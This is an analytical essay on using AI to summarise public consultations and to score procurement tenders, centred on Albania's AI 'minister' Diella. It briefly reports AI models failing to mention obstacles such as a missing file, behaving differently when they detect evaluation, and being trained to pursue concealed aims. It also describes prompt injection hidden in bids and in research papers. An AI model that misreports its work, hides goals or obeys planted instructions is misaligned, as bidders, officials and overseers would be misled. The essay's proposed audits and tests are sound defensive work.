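| The 3 responses about the gas main | all wrong (F1 = 0) | all correct (F1 = 1) |
| The other 997 responses | all correct | 397 correct, 600 with one of two themes missing (F1 = 0.67) |
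| Average F1 | 0.997 | 0.80 |

The town should prefer program Y, although X has a nearly perfect score. The check on rankings would not reveal the problem either, because in the benefits test the Incubator for AI left out every theme that appeared in fewer than 5 per cent of responses, and only 0.3 per cent mention the gas main.

Reading a random sample works well for finding common themes. If one respondent in 20 raises a theme, officials who read 59 responses have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. For the same chance of seeing a mention of the gas main, they would have to read about 630 of the 1,000. An election audit can rely on a small sample because it estimates a total, but in a consultation a single response may change the decision.

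The Department for Transport's tool looks separately for rare themes, which it calls "golden insights". This is the right idea, but in the blind test the tool found only about 75 per cent of the themes that human analysts had found, even though it read every response. Officials could also have a language model flag every response with a factual claim that would change the plan if true, and then read those responses themselves. If it flagged 5,000 out of 100,000, reading them at 19 seconds each would take about 26 hours. Checking the claims would take longer, particularly if a campaign had made some of them up.

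Simpler sorting loses more information. Lee (2026), in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule. A program that did only this would record the gas main only as three votes against the footbridge. Lee adds that US law requires agencies to reason their way to a decision, but experts generally can't explain how an AI system reaches its conclusions. An agency could partly meet this objection by checking the output against the comments, if the system shows which comments it used.

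### Testing a machine's summary

Beth Simone Noveck, who studies how governments can use technology to involve the public, proposes five standards for such summaries in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem*. Officials can already test parts of all five:

| Standard | Possible test today | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity to what people said | Compare the output with that of analysts who have not seen it | Rare points |
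| Plurality and disagreement | Compare the positions in the summary with those in the responses | Whether the minority's reasons come across |
| Traceability to the evidence | Follow each claim back to numbered responses | Points the summary leaves out |
| Contestability by respondents | Let people look up and correct how the tool sorted their response | Errors that nobody looks up |
| A clear link to decisions | Check that officials answered each main point | Whether the point made any difference |

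Traceability is the easiest to test. A program can confirm that every quotation appears in the response it cites and that a figure such as "412 people mentioned cost" matches the number of responses listed for it. Someone still has to judge whether those responses mention cost, but checking a sample is enough.

Traceability also makes it easier for respondents to contest the result. Each could receive a private number and use it to look up the themes assigned to their response, much as Swiss voters compare return codes. If a tool misfiled 2 per cent of 100,000 responses and one respondent in 20 checked, about 100 people would find an error. Publishing all the responses would let outsiders check the assigned themes too, but people who write about their health or income may not want their responses made public.

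Fidelity is harder to test because every sentence in a summary can be true while the summary still omits an important point. One test would be to plant made-up responses containing unusual but important points and check whether those points reach the officials. If a tool missed 5 per cent of such points, it would have less than a 5 per cent chance of catching all 59 in a test that planted 59. Catching them all would therefore be good evidence that the tool misses fewer than 5 per cent, provided that the planted points were as hard to recognise as real ones. Officials would have to announce the practice in advance and remove the planted responses before counting the rest.

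Language models tend to summarise minority opinions less well than other opinions, so their summaries of disagreement need a separate test. Officials could show people from each side the summary of their own position and ask what is missing. To show how the consultation affected decisions, they could publish the change they made in response to each point, or their reason for making none. Readers could then judge the reasons, but they still could not tell whether officials had already made up their minds.

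## Giving an official's decisions to an AI system

Officials who read a machine's summary of a consultation still make the decision themselves. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, went further by presenting an AI system called Diella as a government minister. The EU's Institute for Security Studies (EUISS, 2025) says Diella's job is to oversee public procurement, in which a government buys roads, medicines or software from private firms. Firms bid in a competition called a tender and officials choose the winner, so a corrupt official can award the contract in return for a bribe. Rama promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (Tirana Times, 2025).

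### What Diella has done so far

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the Albanian government's website for public services. Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, reports that the National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. ebizforum's *Diella*, a promotional profile, credits it with 972,000 interactions by September 2025 and with putting its digital seal on 36,000 documents. This work was clerical and did not require choosing between competing firms.

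The appointment gave Diella a title and public appearances. On 18 September 2025, parliament watched a video in which Diella's avatar, a woman in traditional dress, defended its role, saying it was "not here to replace people, but to help them" (Fortune, 2025). DW points out that people may have written the script.

The procurement system has taken longer. In March 2025 Rama said it would be ready by the end of 2026 and would work without human contact in 95 per cent of the process, according to A2 CNN's *From zero capacity, procurement with 360-degree artificial intelligence* (2025). By May 2026 experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications and the World Bank had raised no objection to them, Rama told a press conference published by the Albanian Government Council of Ministers. But on 17 November 2026 he was still saying that the government was ready to start building the system,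 in a speech printed in Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj* gives the economy minister's target for bringing AI into procurement as autumn of next year, apparently 2027, but the headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026) suggests autumn 2026.

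Diella therefore does not appear to have decided any tenders by December 2026. Neither the government's statements nor the main news reports identify a contract it awarded or a bid it rejected. The record is thin, though, and some of it suggests otherwise. Charter 97 relays a December 2025 analysis by the German Council on Foreign Relations, which credited Diella with making procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. It is hard to see how Diella could have done this if the government had not begun to build the system. Rama has also told procurement officials that the move to AI was at "an advanced stage", with little human intervention left in much of the work. A list of tenders showing what Diella did in each would settle the question.

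### Who answers for it

Legally, people remain in charge. The presidential decree of September 2025 made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella. In the speech to procurement officials, published by the Albanian Government Council of Ministers, he promised that the "competent commission" would still make the final decision and that anyone could review the process by hand. In November, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni*, he said losing bidders would be able to check it page by page. If the government keeps this promise, bidders will be able to check the process more closely than many human committees allow.

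However, the plan has Diella do much more than advise the commission at the end. Rama's list includes market research, drafting technical specifications, calculating the maximum price, evaluating offers and monitoring the contract. The early steps can decide the winner, for example if the specification for new ambulances requires a wheelbase that only one manufacturer offers. A losing bidder who checks the scoring will find no mistake, because the unfairness is in the specification. The commission may not check Diella's work closely, since many reviewers of the Consult tool's work spent only seconds on each response.

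It is also unclear who would answer for a fault in the system itself. AKSHI is an office under the prime minister's authority, as Tirana Times notes, and a new state-owned company, Albanian Digital Solutions, will work alongside it. Brojka (2026) argues in *AI in public Procurement* that governments need a legal framework for using AI responsibly. In August 2026 the Albanian government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). In these statements, Rama neither identifies the model that will evaluate bids nor promises outsiders access to its instructions and test results. The audit trail he promises would let a bidder see how Diella treated a bid, but not how it would have treated the same bid from another firm.

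AKSHI, the agency that built Diella, is itself under investigation. In December 2025 prosecutors announced the house arrest of its director and deputy director. They accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. By August 2026 prosecutors had charged the two directors and two company owners, but had not indicted anyone. Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders, according to IntelliNews. Still, the people who write an AI system's instructions can take bribes, and Alfapress, relaying the *New York Times*, reports the worry that someone could program such a system to ignore certain evidence of corruption.

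### Why nobody can prove a learned model correct

Suppose a city wants a road repaired and scores each bid out of 100. A bid gets up to 60 points for price, calculated as 60 times the lowest price divided by the bid's own price. The other 40 points are for quality, which is scored from 0 to 100 and multiplied by 0.4.

| Bidder | Price | Price points | Quality score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
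| A | €1.0 million | 60 | 70 | 88 |
| B | €1.2 million | 50 | 90 | 86 |

Anyone can check the points for price with a calculator, and a programmer could prove that a program computes them correctly. The quality score comes from reading perhaps 200 pages about materials, staff and night work. No formula gives the right number of points for a plan to keep traffic moving, which is why a government might want a language model to read it. But a machine-checked proof needs an exact statement of what the program should compute, and nobody can write one that defines the right score.

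Researchers have proved properties of some learned systems when they could state precisely what the system must do. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified small neural networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. The inputs were a few numbers, such as distance and speed, so the team could specify how a network must respond when the other aircraft was far away and much slower. Each network had only 300 artificial neurons between its inputs and outputs. Large language models, by contrast, have billions of adjustable numbers and take any text as input.

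A model's judgement can also vary with the wording of its instructions, as GPT-4o's estimates of people's satisfaction did. If new wording raised B's quality score from 90 to 96, B's total would rise to 88.4 and B would win the contract, though neither score would be a miscalculation. Officials could word the question in 20 different ways and check whether the winner changes. If it does, the bids are too close for the model to rank reliably, and people should decide.

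That would not reveal a preference that persists through every rewording. Epoch AI tested recent models on its own research work and found that they preferred their own output to better human work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). If the same holds for tenders, a firm could gain a few points, without breaking any rule, by having the evaluator's model write its bid.

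### Instructions hidden in a bid

Language models receive both their instructions and the documents they evaluate as text, and cannot reliably distinguish the two. A bidder can therefore include an instruction to the model where human readers will overlook it. In the road tender, this would need to raise B's quality score by only six points. The same technique, prompt injection, distorted AI-written consensus statements in an experiment, and people already try it elsewhere. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported finding 17 research papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give favourable verdicts.

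Part of Rama's plan would help against this. Diella would collect the facts about each business from more than 40 public registries, so that firms need not gather paperwork and officials cannot tamper with it. A bidder has little opportunity to write instructions into a tax record that comes straight from the registry. But the bidder still has to supply the technical offer.

Officials could limit the damage by giving the model a narrower job. For example, it could find the page where each bidder states the length of its guarantee, and a published rule could then award two points per year. A hidden instruction might still make the model report the wrong number of years, but an official could check the page. But officials could then reward only what can be counted, so a clever plan for keeping traffic moving would earn nothing.

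### Who can change the model

Officials may end up using a different model from the one they tested, because the company that runs it can update it. The US government cited this kind of control in a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had sought assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

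On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026). In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

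A customer who uses a model over the internet has to trust the supplier not to change it. The public also has to trust its own government, which could secretly edit the model's instructions the night before a tender closes. Albania's citizens would have to worry about both, since American companies supply the country's technology and a state agency operates it.

One remedy is to freeze the system before bids arrive. The government could deposit a copy of the model and its instructions with an independent auditor and publish a hash of the files, which would no longer match if anyone altered them. A losing bidder could then ask the auditor to rerun the evaluation. A matching result would confirm which model had scored the bid, but not that the score was fair. This approach requires the model's files, which companies rarely hand over for their strongest models, so a government might have to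 choose a weaker model that anyone can download. A frozen model also keeps any faults that its maker later corrects in newer versions.

### Three kinds of evidence about a model

Without a proof, officials have to rely on evidence about how a model behaves, and the most direct way to get it is testing. A model that passes 3,000 independent tests for a certain error probably makes that error less than once in a thousand bids, provided the bids are like those in the tests. Dishonest bidders will look for unusual bids that the testers left out.

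Models can also behave differently when they are being tested. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026) that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being evaluated. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles such as a missing file. In a tender, such a model might score a bid without reporting that it could not open the bid's safety certificate.

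*Interpretability* research looks for evidence in a model's internal calculations. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only ask the model questions, did not. This is encouraging for auditors who get full access, but a government that rents a model is in the fourth team's position. The teams also knew there was something to find. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how a model arrived at particular answers, but its method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts tried.

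The third kind of evidence is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. A person or a second program can read it and might notice that the model gave weight to a bidder's political connections. This is the easiest evidence for a commission to use, and it could go into the audit trail that Rama promises. But a model may not write down everything that affected its answer. The UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that recent models are harder to oversee by reading their reasoning, and that other methods cannot yet fully replace it.

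These methods can find faults, and a model that passes all three deserves more confidence than an untested one. But none of them can show that no faults remain, and when a contract is worth millions, someone will be paid to look for any that do.

### Letting the public set the values

Even an honest evaluator needs information about what the public wants. An official awarding a road contract could favour the lowest price, the least disruption or local jobs. A language model making the same decision will weigh these goals in some way, whether or not anyone has chosen how.

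*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried to let the public choose a model's principles. In Anthropic's usual method, the company writes a "constitution", a list of principles in plain language. The model criticises and revises its own answers using these principles. It then compares pairs of answers, and further training makes it more likely to give the kind it preferred. In the experiment, about 1,000 Americans, chosen to be broadly representative, supplied the principles instead. They submitted 1,127 statements on Polis, the platform where participants vote on each other's statements, and cast 38,252 votes, or about 34 each.

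Polis sorted the participants into two groups with different opinions. The researchers wanted statements that both groups supported, so they used a score that multiplies the groups' levels of agreement:

∏ (A + 1) / (N + 2),

where N is the number of people in a group who voted on the statement and A the number who agreed. If 450 of 500 people agree in each of two groups, the score is about 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. If everyone in one group agrees but only half of the other does, it is about 0.5. The researchers removed duplicates and rewrote the most widely supported statements as principles. About half of the resulting ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

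A model trained on the public's principles showed less bias than one trained on Anthropic's, across nine categories such as age and disability, and did about as well in language and mathematics. Public input can therefore change a model without making it less capable. The experiment is weaker evidence that the public can control a model, because Anthropic chose the question and edited the answers. A principle such as "be objective" also doesn't specify how many points a traffic plan should get.

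Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, object that such projects often combine people's preferences by simple improvised methods, without asking which axioms the methods satisfy. They propose treating the finished AI system as a voting rule. It receives a request X and the stated preferences P₁, …, Pₙ of *n* stakeholders, and produces an outcome

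*f*(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y.

Researchers can then test the system against axioms from voting theory. *Participation*, for example, requires that nobody gets a worse outcome by stating their preferences than by staying silent. *Unanimity* requires that the system never produces an outcome if everybody prefers another one it could have produced.

Learned systems will not satisfy such axioms every time, so Bachmann and colleagues suggest measuring how often they fail. Suppose ten groups, including drivers, parents and shopkeepers, state their wishes about road contracts, and a tester runs 200 requests. For each request, the tester compares the results with and without each group's wishes, making 2,000 comparisons in total. If a group would have done better by staying silent in 60 of them, the system violates the participation axiom 3 per cent of the time. A second test removes everybody's wishes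 and checks whether all ten groups prefer that outcome, which would mean the consultation had made things worse.

The axioms need to be chosen carefully, because even a system that ignores everyone satisfies anonymity, which requires equal treatment of all stakeholders. Measuring violations also requires knowing which of two outcomes each group prefers. Bachmann and colleagues expect other models to predict this from a short description of the group's wishes, so a biased prediction could hide a violation, as it did for the shopkeepers on the invented high street. They have not yet tested the proposal on a real system, and there is no standard set of requests to test with.

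People can also game the process that collects the wishes. Collective Constitutional AI had some protection because the organisers recruited the participants, and few of them had much to gain. If a government invited everyone to write the principles for awarding its contracts, construction firms would have good reason to send their employees. The scoring formula is meant to protect minorities, but it could also let a small organised group block a popular statement. Suppose 50 people join the two groups of 500 and vote against a statement that 90 per cent of the others support. If Polis counts them as part of one of the existing groups, the score falls from 0.81 to 0.73. But if they vote alike on enough other statements for Polis to treat them as a third group, the formula multiplies the score by 1/52, and it drops below 0.02.

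For decisions about numbers, such as the highest acceptable rate of wrongly rejected bids, Bachmann and colleagues point to the median, which limits strategic voting here as it did for the library's budget. But people must first agree on what to measure, and Utah's legislators showed how much that choice can matter. Bachmann and colleagues know of no method for choosing the measures and the limits together.

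### Should a language model decide at all?

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, argue that language models should be kept "well clear of formal democratic decision-making processes". They reviewed projects in which models summarise public submissions, combine opinions into group statements, stand in for individual voters or lead discussions. They argue that some parts of democracy are valuable in themselves, so automating them loses something even if the results are good. For example, if a program predicted every citizen's vote correctly, the citizens would still not have voted. They also argue that because people disagree deeply and have unequal power, those on the losing side of a decision need a fair and transparent procedure, which a model's output should not replace. They see more promise in using models to help people find information and hold their leaders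 to account.

The first argument is about values, so neither better models nor experiments can settle it. The second depends partly on facts, and the evidence so far supports it. A few companies control the strongest models, outsiders cannot fully check them, and instructions hidden in a document can influence them. The argument applies more strongly to political choices that a community should make for itself, such as whether to build a road or a school, than to factual checks. Few people would mind if an AI system replaced the official who looks up whether a bidder has paid its taxes.

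The case for a system like Diella is that a model with known faults may be better than a committee of officials whose faults nobody can measure. Koha reports that Rama calls Albania "a country of cousins", where it is hard to be completely fair. An official who favours a cousin's firm can always find a reason to choose it in 200 pages of plans. An auditor can test a model for such favouritism by submitting the same bid under two firms' names and comparing the scores. The test would fail with officials because they would recognise the second copy, but it works on a model that has no memory of the first run. The auditor can repeat it 1,000 times and publish the results.

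This is a strong argument for testing, but there is no evidence yet that Diella would pass. Rama's own figures also suggest that ordinary reforms can achieve a lot. Contracts awarded without a competition fell from 31 per cent of procedures in 2012 to 2.4 per cent last year. In 2025, 23 per cent of Albanian contracts had only one bidder, compared with 32.3 per cent in the EU. All of this happened before the new system existed. The figures do not rule out corruption, because a firm that has bribed an official can arrange for a friend to submit a losing bid. The alleged rigging at AKSHI also took place while the figures were improving.

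Replacing many officials with one system also means that a single failure can affect far more decisions. Rama says that thousands of people handle thousands of tenders each year. If there are 5,000 tenders, each with its own official, and 2 per cent of officials are corrupt, about 100 tenders a year will be rigged. If a single administrator controls the model and has a 2 per cent chance of being corrupt, the average number of rigged tenders is the same, but all 5,000 could be rigged in a year when the administrator is corrupt. A single system is easier to audit than thousands of people, so the risk may be worth taking if independent auditors have full access. It would be reckless if only the agency that runs the system could inspect it.

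Diella could not prevent some corruption, because no evaluator, human or machine, can award a contract to a firm that has been frightened out of competing. Prosecutors suspect that in 2025 somebody kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders.

Albania could test the rest before it lets Diella's scores count. It could have the system evaluate several hundred old tenders, with some firms' names swapped and hidden instructions planted in some bids, and let an independent body publish the errors. The AKSHI tenders would be particularly useful because prosecutors have already examined them for signs of rigging. There is time to do this first if the target is autumn 2027.
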